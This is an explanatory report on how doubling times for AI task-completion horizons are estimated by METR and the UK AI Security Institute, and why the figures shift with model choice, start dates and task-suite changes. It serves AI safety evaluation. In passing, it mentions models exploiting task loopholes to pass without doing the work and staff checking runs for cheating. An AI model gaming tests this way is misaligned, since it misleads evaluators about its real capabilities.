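# Why estimates of AI capability doubling times keep changing, and how safety thresholds can allow for it

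## What is a capability doubling time, and which figures have been published?

A capability doubling time is an estimate of how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is improving. It is the number of months it takes for the length of tasks the best AI models can complete to double, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. For example, if the best models in April complete about half of one-hour tasks, and the best models in October complete about half of two-hour tasks, the doubling time over that period is six months.

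Most of the published figures come from two organisations. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the method in March 2025 and applies it mainly to software work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses it for cybersecurity. Their estimates have changed. For example, AISI put the doubling time for cyber tasks at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026, and the next models it reported on exceeded both trends.

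To estimate a doubling time, evaluators first convert each model's test results into a single task length, called the model's time horizon, and then measure how fast the horizons of successive models grow.

### Timing the tasks and running the models

A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, at which evaluators expect a model to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) define it formally in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They let p(t) be the model's average success rate on all tasks of a certain kind that take humans time t. If p(t) falls steadily as t grows, only one task length has a success rate of exactly 50%, and that length is the 50% horizon. A horizon therefore always depends on the set of tasks as well as the model.

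Measuring tasks by how long they take people solves an old problem with benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. Models start out near zero on a new benchmark and some years later score close to 100%, after which their scores no longer show which models are better. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein explained that people tracking progress over many years had to compare one benchmark with the next by feel. Using human time let METR compare models from 2019 and 2025 on the same scale.

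*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. Its task suite, or fixed set of test tasks, comes from three sources. Sixty-six very short items take a person 1 to 30 seconds; in one, the person picks which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take from a minute to around 30 hours. The last seven are machine learning research problems of about eight hours each. In the middle of the range, a person needs about 9 minutes to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and 56 minutes to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples.

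METR then paid skilled professionals to do the tasks and timed them. The measured time is the task's human baseline, and Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Where several people succeeded at the same task, METR took the geometric mean of their times, which reduces the effect of one very slow person. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR excluded failed attempts and used an expert's estimate for tasks without usable timings. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of tasks with estimated times at 29% in the larger suite of 228 tasks that METR adopted in January 2026. AISI relies more on estimates, having timed human experts on somewhat over a third of its cyber tasks.

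Evaluators give the models the same tests. They place each model in a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs it step by step, and limit how much text it may read and write. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its current results, describes six independent runs per task. A scoring program marks most runs as success or failure, and METR's staff check suspicious ones for cheating.

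### From test results to a time horizon

Each model now has a list of tasks, each with a human time and a record of passes and fails. The evaluator draws a smooth falling curve through these results, using logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The logarithms are natural. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is σ(0), or one half, which matches the definition of h. Longer tasks make the bracket negative and push p towards 0, while shorter tasks push it towards 1. The larger β is, the more sharply success drops as task length passes h. Fitting the curve means finding the values of h and β that best match the passes and fails, with less weight given to tasks from large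 groups of similar ones.

The 80% horizon comes off the same curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and σ(x) reaches 0.8 when x = log 4. Setting β(log h − log t) equal to log 4 and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

For example, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page whose figures come from METR's data file, lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. These horizons correspond to a β of about 0.6, because 4^(1/0.6) is about 10.1 and 720 minutes divided by 10.1 is 71 minutes. On the same curve, the predicted success rate is 82% for a one-hour task and 40% for a 24-hour task.

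The ratio between the two horizons therefore depends only on β, and β differs from model to model. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β near 0.86. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has a 50% horizon of about 6.4 hours in Metavert's list, barely half that of Opus 4.6, and yet a longer 80% horizon, about 90 minutes. The uncertainty on both numbers is far too wide to rank the two models, but a headline that names only one success level can plainly favour either. (Readers who compare β across papers should know that Nguyen and Fithian use logarithms to base 2, so that a β of 0.6 appears in their notation as about 0.42.)

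The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so its shape can't adapt much to the data. One of the paper's lead authors pointed out an odd consequence in a METR note on the method's limits: a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very long tasks, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve. He would have preferred a more flexible curve but thought the task suite was too small to support much more flexibility. Nguyen and Fithian have since fitted a more flexible curve, with a bend common to all models, and it predicts held-out results better. In their fit, difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

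### From time horizons to a doubling time

Release dates play no part in anything so far. They enter in the second stage, where the evaluator plots the horizon of each leading model against its release date and fits a straight line:

log₂(h) = a + s · date

On a base-2 logarithmic scale, one unit up the vertical axis is one doubling. The slope s is the number of doublings per month, so the doubling time is 1/s months. If the best horizon goes from 30 minutes to 4 hours in 14 months, it has grown eightfold, which is three doublings. The doubling time is therefore 14/3, or about 4.7 months.

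Fitting a straight line on this logarithmic scale treats growth as exponential. METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic trends on its data up to March 2025, and the exponential fit much better. AISI describes its own exponential curve as an imperfect model and not a forecast. Kwa and colleagues did extrapolate their trend, and estimated that AI would reach tasks that take people one working month between late 2028 and early 2031.

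The trend line is fitted to estimated horizons, so any error in them affects its slope. In the example above, suppose the later model's true horizon was 8 hours instead of 4. The horizon then doubled four times in 14 months, or once every 3.5 months. If the true horizon was 2 hours, the doubling time is 7 months. According to the METR note, the error in a single horizon estimate has typically been about a factor of two in either direction, and is larger for recent models.

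If every human time in the suite is too long by the same factor, all the horizons rise together and the slope of the trend doesn't change. Errors that grow with task length do more harm because they change the slope. The METR note treats these as a fairly minor problem for the long-run trend, because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings. One doubling too many or too few at the far end changes the slope by only about 8%, whereas the same error over a recent stretch of three doublings changes it by a third. Tom Cunningham, also at METR, had raised the related concern that most of the longer tasks have no measured human time, so consistently misjudging their length could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

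ErnestScribbler (2026), an outside analyst, tested part of this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by rerunning METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. Individual horizons were much less stable. An error the size of the usual spread between people shifts them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not rule out that METR had more skilled people working on the harder tasks, which would bias the slope of the trend line.

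### What a time horizon does not mean

The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person. The most common mistake is to read them as hours of unattended work by an AI. Even Metavert's page, which is careful with the numbers, opens by describing METR's measure as how long a system can work independently. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

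An 8-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can do a day's work in someone's job. METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and need little background knowledge, so the fair comparison is with a new hire or a freelancer on the first day, who can be much slower than an insider. When METR tried its method on repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. Models also do worse on messier tasks of the same length, and most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. METR also notes that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work a company can automate, because the remaining failures may take more human effort to fix.

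Figures for one field do not apply to another either. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar curve to nine existing benchmarks and found similar exponential growth in time horizons of very different lengths. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, but those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

Even within the suite, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours can be much more likely to succeed at some two-hour tasks than at others. When OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, METR looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. Someone who wants to hand over work without checking it needs a success rate far higher than 50%, perhaps 98% for critical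 tasks, and METR cannot measure a horizon at that level. To measure one at 99%, it would need something like 300 varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty tasks.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shows how much detail a careful statement needs. It reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes. This result applies to tasks that resemble those in AISI's suite, under AISI's own test setup and its cap of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write).

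### What the confidence intervals cover

Both organisations publish a range around each horizon, calculated by bootstrapping. They draw a new set of results at random from the original set, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all, and fit the curve again. They repeat this many times, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the 95% confidence interval. METR draws groups of related tasks first, then tasks within those groups, then single attempts. AISI resamples tasks and runs a thousand times. METR also refits the second line to get an interval for the doubling time.

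Such an interval shows only how much the estimate might change with a new set of tasks of the same kind. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the lead author wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. For Opus 4.6, the interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, even though she works at METR and already thought her January forecast, a median of 24 hours by the end of 2026, was much too conservative. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than these intervals suggest, because all the models face the same tasks and an unusually easy set raises every model's estimate.

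The interval omits several sources of error. METR's procedure treats the human times as exact, and ErnestScribbler found that horizon intervals widen by 14% when those times are treated as uncertain. Counting failed human attempts as evidence of difficulty would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The resampling also does not vary the shape of the curve or the choice of field, so a doubling time with a tight interval can still be a poor guide to tasks unlike those in the suite.

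### The published figures

The table lists the main estimates by date. The last column converts each one into growth over a year, which makes the differences easier to see.

| Date | Source | Tasks and success level | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Kwa and colleagues (METR) | Software, 50% | About 7 months, since 2019 | 3.3× |
| November 2025 | AISI | Cyber, 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8× |
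| January 2026 | METR (2026) | Software, 50% | 131 days (107–161), since 2023 | 6.9× |
| February 2026 | AISI | Cyber, 80% | 4.7 months, since late 2024 | 5.9× |
| May 2026 | AISI | Cyber, 80% | No new figure; two models far above the trend | – |
| October 2026 (file last updated in May) | Metavert, from METR's data | Software, 50% | About 129 days (104–158), since 2023 | 7.1× |

The rows differ in field, success level and period, so they are not successive measurements of one quantity. METR's January figure followed a change in its task suite. METR's doubling times for the whole period since 2019 are longer than those since 2023, at 196 days in January and about 188 in the current file, according to Poleg's *The Task Horizon*. The two models that exceeded AISI's trend were Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and AISI left open whether they marked a faster trend or a one-off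 jump. For a more direct comparison, AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results at the 80% success level since late 2024.

METR has moved on from the suite used for the last row. On 20 November 2026 it published new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new plot adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models lag on work that calls for judgement. For example, AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

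Many AI developers have committed to using capability measurements to decide which safeguards their models need, and a doubling time is one way to estimate how long they have to prepare those safeguards. If a dangerous level of capability is three doublings above today's best models, a doubling time of 8 months leaves 24 months to prepare, while one of 4.7 months leaves about 14.

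## How far can a few models and a choice of start date move the figure?

A published doubling time usually comes from fitting a straight line to about a dozen points, one for each leading model. METR counted 11 state-of-the-art models in its January 2026 update, and AISI says only that it has a small number. With so few points, the estimate can move by months even if progress is steady, because one model's horizon was overestimated or because the analyst chose a different start year.

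### The error in a fitted slope

The doubling time is the inverse of the trend line's slope, so its uncertainty comes from the uncertainty in the slope. For an ordinary least-squares line, the standard error of the slope is

σ / √Σ(t − t̄)²

Here σ is the typical distance between a model's measured horizon and the trend line, in doublings. Each t is a model's release date in months, t̄ is the average of those dates, and Σ sums over all the models. The standard error grows with the scatter of the horizons and shrinks as the release dates spread out. If the models' errors are independent, the fitted slope falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true slope about 95% of the time.

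If eight models come out at even intervals over 18 months and the true doubling time is 4.7 months, the slope is 1/4.7, or 0.213 doublings a month, and the best horizon grows about 14-fold over the period. If each horizon is typically off by a factor of two, σ is one doubling. The square root in the formula is 16.7, so the standard error is 1/16.7, or 0.06. The 95% interval for the slope is 0.213 ± 0.118, or 0.095 to 0.330. Inverting the two ends gives doubling times of 10.5 and 3.0 months.

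The interval for the slope is symmetric, but the interval for the doubling time reaches 5.8 months above the true value and only 1.7 months below it. The doubling time is the inverse of the slope, so it changes more when the slope falls than when the slope rises by the same amount. Lowering the slope from 0.2 to 0.1 doublings per month adds five months to the doubling time, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 subtracts less than two. If the slope's interval includes zero, the doubling time has no upper limit.

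Published intervals have the same shape when the data are noisy. In *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the experimental research taste of AI systems with that of human experts, one doubling time is 14.6 months, with a 95% interval of 8.4 to 29.8 months. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) inverts the ends of the slope's interval in the way described above. It then keeps only the measures with a good fit and a positive, reasonably narrow interval, which leaves 158 of the 298 in its database. Selecting doubling times this way leaves out the trends whose pace is least certain.

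A typical error of a factor of two may be too large. METR's usual error bars, a factor of two in each direction, are meant to cover 95% of cases, so the typical error is nearer half a doubling, which narrows the interval in the example to between 3.7 and 6.5 months. But the bars are wider for recent models, and real models also scatter around the trend because some are better for their date than others. An analyst also has to estimate σ from the same eight points. With a σ of one doubling, allowing for this widens the interval to between 2.8 and 15 months.

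Adding models narrows the interval less than lengthening the period does. With a σ of one doubling, 16 models over the same 18 months give an interval of 3.3 to 8.1 months, while eight models over 36 months give 3.7 to 6.5 months.

A revised version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) explains that, before publication, METR had data on only nine models, from 2023 and 2024. These gave a doubling time of about six months, with very wide error bars, and the 2024 models alone gave about three months. METR then wrote the suite's very short tasks so that it could measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and extend the trend back to 2019. The longer trend gave a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240.

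### One unusual model

Models at either end of the period have the most influence on the slope, because the formula for a fitted line weights each point by its distance from the average date. Suppose seven of the eight models in the example sit exactly on the trend and the last is at four times the trend value. The estimated doubling time falls from 4.7 months to 3.6. If the first model is four times too high instead, the estimate rises to 6.8 months. The same error in either of the two middle models moves it by only about 0.2 months.

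The newest model has the most influence on the latest figures, and its horizon is usually the least certain. METR's results page gives no horizon for GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 or Claude Opus 4.7, which are among the newest models. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. It has limited capacity and tends to prioritize evaluations that bear on risks from AI autonomy. The most recent end of the trend line therefore depends partly on which models METR had time to test.

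An exceptional model can move the trend line less than in the example. When AISI calculated a trend from METR's software results, adding Claude Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4 months.

### Where the line starts

The start date affects only the precision of the estimate if growth is exponential at one constant rate. If the rate has changed, a single fitted line blends the old and new rates in proportions that depend on the start date. The eight-model example can be extended back by 18 months, with models at the same even spacing and horizons doubling every 10 months in the added period. A line fitted to all 36 months then gives a doubling time of 6.4 months, although horizons never grew at that rate. A line fitted to only the last 18 months gives 4.7 months.

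The published data show this effect. METR calculated doubling times from three start dates for both its current task suite, version 1.1, and its predecessor. The first figure for version 1.1 uses the older suite's estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest. Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, reported doubling times from two start dates in a separate study of offensive cyber tasks. The study used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

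| Data | Since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, suite 1.1 | 196 days | 131 days (107–161) | 89 days |
| METR, first suite | 196 days | 165 days (129–211) | 109 days |
| Lyptus Research, cyber | 9.8 months | – | 5.7 months |

Moving the start date from 2019 to 2024 changes the estimated doubling time by 87 days on the first suite and 107 days on suite 1.1. On the latter, horizons grow 3.6-fold a year with the 2019 start date and 17-fold with the 2024 one, though the two estimates use overlapping sets of models. The two suites' estimates also differ from 2023 onwards, by at most 34 days, because METR changed some of the tasks.

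Clark (2026) reports in the newsletter *Import AI 452* that only GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in the Lyptus study came out before 2024. Those three models account for most of the difference between the study's long-run doubling time of 9.8 months and its shorter estimate of 5.7 months. The longest time horizon in the study grew from about 30 seconds in 2019 to about three hours in 2026, which is roughly 8.5 doublings in seven years, or one every ten months. That is close to the long-run figure, so the models in between add little to it. Peters, who founded the group, told his funders that it grew out of his earlier work. That work (Peters, 2025) found a doubling time of roughly five months across five cyber benchmarks, but it gave each model only one attempt per task.

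A later start date makes the estimate more current but much less precise. Using only the last four models in the eight-model example nearly triples the standard error, because there are fewer points over a shorter period. With a σ of one doubling, the 95% interval for the doubling time then runs from 1.8 months to no growth. METR gives no interval for its figure of 89 days. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in their 2024–2025 trend because only seven frontier models fell in that period, but it made a large difference to their forecast. On the long-run trend, their central date for AI that can do one-month software tasks was mid-2029, while on the recent trend half the probability fell in 2027 or even late 2026.

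Analysts disagree about how far back to go. In January 2026, METR's lead author still counted the long-run doubling time of six to seven months among the METR paper's most important results. An independent reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, gives 4.3 months for the models on suite 1.1, with a range of 3.7 to 5.1 that its author considers too narrow. Adding the older models creates a visible bend in the data that is hard to fit with a single smooth trend, and the author sees little reason to include them. If the pace really changed in 2024, the recent rate is more relevant to someone preparing safeguards for next year's models. The long-run rate is better measured, and it is the safer guide if the recent speed-up was chance.

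Choosing the start date after looking at the data is also risky, because growth never looks perfectly even. An analyst who picks the date at which the line seems to steepen will tend to find a short doubling time after it. One remedy is to treat the date as uncertain too. *TasteVal* resampled its data at random 1,000 times, each time choosing the break date afresh by testing where two lines fit best. The doubling time after the break was stable across variations of the method, but its 95% interval was still wide, at 1.7 to 5.0 months.

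### How AISI went from 8 months to 4.7

The periods behind AISI's two estimates suggest a less dramatic change than the revision seems to show. The estimates are only about three months apart, which makes it look as if cyber progress sped up by 70% over one winter.

The 8-month figure appears in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It covers early 2023 to mid-2025, when the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate grew from less than ten minutes to over an hour. AISI called the figure "an estimated upper bound", so the true doubling time could already have been shorter. AISI also noted that it had sometimes tested later versions of older models but plotted the results at the models' original release dates, which may make progress look slower than it was.

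AISI started the February figure in late 2024 because reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, emerged then. The two periods therefore overlap by less than a year, and both figures can be right even if progress did not speed up after mid-2025. Suppose horizons doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024. The last nine months of the first estimate would then contain about two of its nearly four doublings, leaving about two for the 21 months before that, or one every 11 months. A line fitted to the whole period would still give a doubling time near eight months.

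AISI's figure changed by a factor of 1.7, and a new start date can produce a revision of that size. Lyptus's figure also changed by a factor of 1.7 when it moved its start date from 2019 to 2024. METR's changed by a factor of 1.5 between start dates of 2023 and 2024, which is closer to the change AISI made to its start date.

AISI rules out one other explanation, the move from a 50% success rate in the original chart to 80% in February, because its November estimate was 8 months at both levels. It also explains that it capped how much text the models could use so that results would stay comparable over time. But it does not say how much of the revision came from the new start date and how much from models released since the first estimate. The doubling time since early 2023 on the February data and the doubling time since late 2024 on the November data would settle this, but AISI published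 neither. It also does not say what effect human timings had. Experts had estimated the task lengths behind the 8-month chart, but by the later analysis AISI had timed people on over a third of its tasks.

AISI describes the February figure as an acceleration. Growth probably has been faster since late 2024 than before, since METR's and Lyptus's data also suggest this, but the revision is weak evidence that anything changed between November and February. AISI's comparison with METR's software results, which also gave a figure near four months, adds no evidence of such a change because AISI started that trend with the first reasoning models too.

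### Leaving out one model at a time

A common way to check a trend with few points is to remove each model in turn, refit the line, and report the range of results. When AISI did this for its 4.7-month estimate, the results ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, so the estimate does not depend heavily on any single model released before Mythos Preview.

The leave-one-out range is much narrower than a confidence interval, though the two are easy to confuse. In the eight-model example, a σ of half a doubling would typically produce a leave-one-out range about as wide as AISI's, or about one month. The 95% confidence interval for the same models is 3.7 to 6.5 months, which is nearly three months wide. The interval is wider because it allows for all eight models' results having been different, while the leave-one-out range only reflects removing one model at a time.

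Leaving out one model at a time can also miss the effect of two unusual models released close together. If the last two models in the example both land four times above the trend, the estimate falls to 3.1 months. Removing either one raises it only to 3.4, because the other still pulls the line up. The leave-one-out range is 2.8 to 3.4 months, which is narrow enough to seem reliable but excludes the true value of 4.7. AISI could face this problem when it refits its trend, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out close together and both landed far above the line.

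The check also misses errors that all the models share because they attempt the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between different models' success rates on individual tasks. Much of this reflects task length, since every model does worse on longer tasks. But after they allowed for length and each model's overall ability, a correlation of 0.38 remained, so models tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks. These shared errors leave the slope unchanged only if they are about the same at every task length.

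Suppose instead that the longer tasks are easier than their listed times suggest, and that the effect grows steadily from nothing for the first model in the example to a factor of two for the last. The estimated doubling time falls from 4.7 months to 3.7. The eight points still lie on a straight line, so removing any one of them gives 3.7 again. The leave-one-out range is therefore zero, even though the estimate is a month too short.

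METR calculates its confidence intervals for the doubling time by resampling tasks but not models. The interval of 107 to 161 days therefore allows for an unlucky selection of tasks, but not for the scatter of models around the trend line. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of that scatter separately in their forecast by drawing random sets of models. An interval that covered both sources of uncertainty would need to resample tasks and models together.

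Neither method can detect a mistake in the analysis. Until March 2026, METR's curve-fitting included a penalty term that made every model's success curve slightly too shallow. This tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, which steepened the trend. METR (2026) reported in a review of its modelling choices that the correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%. The doubling time barely changed. Metavert gives about 129 days since 2023 on the corrected data, but METR added new models between the two estimates, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the correction.

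In the same review, METR estimated that 80% of single human timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Tasks with the longest listed times are more likely than others to have times that are too high by chance, which inflates the horizons of the best models most. One rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. If the reduction in the eight-model example grew steadily from zero for the first model to 30% for the last, the doubling time would lengthen from 4.7 months to 5.4. If it reached 60% for the last model, the doubling time would be 7.2 months.

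## Why does changing the test tasks change the trend?

If evaluators replace some of the tasks in a suite, every model's horizon can change, and so can the slope of the trend line. METR's January 2026 revision is the clearest example, because METR estimated the trend since 2023 with both its old suite and its new one. The estimated doubling time was 165 days with the old suite and 131 with the new one, although the revision added no new models.

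### METR's revision of January 2026

The first suite had 170 tasks. METR removed 15 of them, changed 53 and added 73, for a total of 228. Of the 53 changed tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human completion time and 13 got both. Most of the removals and changes dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. The new tasks all came from HCAST, which already supplied most of the suite. They had passed METR's quality checks only after the original paper.

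The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the old one. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and used estimates for the rest, whereas it had timed people on 6 of the original 14. METR also switched evaluation software, but attributes only a small share of the changes to that.

The table shows the 50% horizons of seven models on both suites, in order of release.

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
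|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The new suite lowered the horizon estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, which makes the trend line steeper. The largest changes were to the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and to GPT-5, which came out 21 months apart. On the old suite, the horizon doubled 4.0 times between them, or once every 5.2 months. On the new suite, it doubled 5.9 times, or once every 3.6 months. The doubling time for the trend through all the models changed less, from 165 days to 131, but that still raises growth in a year from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold.

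METR also ran three models on the new suite with the old software, which isolates the effect of changing the tasks. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stayed at 56, and o3's rose from 94 to 116. The table shows the same pattern.

METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. The changes in the table would follow if, compared with old tasks of the same length, the new tasks that take people a few minutes were harder for AI and those that take a few hours were easier. METR considers the new suite an improvement but accepts that it measures a slightly different quantity.

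The new doubling time is just inside the old estimate's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval shows how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. Of the new suite's 228 tasks, 155 came from the old one, and 102 of those were unchanged. Replacing only part of a suite should usually move the estimate less than replacing all of it.

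The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days because the reused horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 fix the early end of the trend line, and the GPT-4 versions are too near the middle of this longer period to change the line's slope much. The points fit a straight line slightly less well than before, though.

METR's two estimates of the trend since 2023 cover the same period, so the difference between them can't show that progress sped up. It can only show that progress may have been faster all along than METR estimated with the old suite. Readers can easily mistake a revision like this for news about AI. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post subtitled "Now 10x/Year", treats the faster estimate as the most relevant part of the update for people who follow AI.

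### Why the slope changes when the ranking does not

The seven models in the table rank in the same order on both suites. The ranking stays the same as long as stronger models pass more tasks than weaker ones, which they do on most reasonable mixes of tasks. The slope of the trend also depends on how quickly tasks become harder for AI as they get longer.

A short calculation shows why. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose each doubling of task length lowers a model's log-odds by b, and each month of progress raises the log-odds on every task by g. After a month, the best model can take on tasks that are g/b doublings longer with the same chance of success. The horizon therefore grows by g/b doublings a month, and

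doubling time = b/g months

On METR's first suite, b averages about 0.6, so the odds of success fall by a factor of about 1.8 with each doubling of task length. If g is 0.15, the doubling time is 4 months. If a new set of tasks has a b of 0.45, the doubling time falls to 3 months, even though the models are improving at the same rate.

The steepness b can also vary along the scale within one suite. The horizons of GPT-4-generation models depend mainly on tasks that take minutes, while those of the newest models depend mainly on tasks that take hours, so changing either group of tasks can change the trend line's slope.

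### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve, or spline, to the results of 26 models, which shows how b varies along METR's scale. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Elsewhere the spline is close to a straight line.

They distinguish two problems that such a stretch causes. First, human time is a poor predictor of which tasks a model will pass, so a longer horizon may not mean much better results on tasks of any given length. Second, equal multiples of the horizon stop being comparable, because a tenfold increase is a much larger step in some parts of the scale than in others.

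The flat stretch may also help explain why the two GPT-4 versions' horizons moved so much in January. Both lie between about 3 and 9 minutes, where tasks of quite different lengths are about equally hard, so a small change in a model's results can shift its horizon a lot. Nguyen and Fithian's spline improved predictions most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and it moved some of those horizons outside METR's 95% intervals.

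The best defence of METR's trend comes from the same analysis. METR's method assumes one steepness for the whole suite, so its published horizons don't speed up as models cross the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it back into human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is an exact match). METR's plot therefore seems to track overall ability on the suite, even where the task lengths it gives in minutes are not quite right. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

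Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the roughly straight relationship to continue for tasks longer than about 30 hours, where the current range ends. Another flat stretch beyond that point would make horizons rise sharply with little improvement in the models, and a steep one would make progress appear to stall. Checks that assume a straight line would not detect either. This already matters for METR's newest results, because METR added much longer tasks in November 2026.

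### A short doubling time from a small gain

If b is close to zero over the whole range of tasks, the doubling time can become very short with hardly any progress. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found a case close to this in ordinary office work. They took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government database of occupations and had 41 models attempt examples of them. People with experience of the work then rated the answers from 1 to 9. Sixty percent of the answers were rated 7 or more, meaning that a manager would accept them without edits.

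The models' success rate barely depended on how long a task takes a person. Making a task ten times longer lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, or about 0.08 per doubling, and cut the success rate by only about 7 percentage points. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%. Because success depended so little on task length, this useful but modest gain corresponds to a doubling time of 2.7 months, which is shorter than METR's 131 days (about 4.3 months).

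The formula shows how misleading that comparison is. For the office tasks, a b of 0.08 and a doubling time of 2.7 months imply that log-odds rose by 0.03 a month. For METR's tasks, a b of 0.6 and a doubling time of 4.3 months imply a rise of about 0.14 a month, nearly five times as much. In a year, the success rate on a task that started at 50% would rise to about 59% at the slower pace and 84% at the faster one. If the office tasks also had a b of 0.6, the same progress would give a doubling time of about 20 months.

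Stricter standards make doubling times harder to interpret. When Mertens and colleagues counted only answers better than an average worker's, the doubling time fell to 1.6 months, which suggested faster progress. But the failure rate took 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve, up from 2.2 to 2.8 years under the looser standard, which suggested slower progress. For this reason, they prefer to report changes in success rates.

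The usual reply is that evaluators should not calculate a time horizon when the curve is so flat. METR adopted such a rule in its July 2025 study of other benchmarks, excluding any benchmark where b was below 0.25 for more than half the models. For example, it excluded tests of video understanding, where Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these results would give the model a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video. The rule would also exclude office tasks with a b of 0.08, but not METR's own suite.

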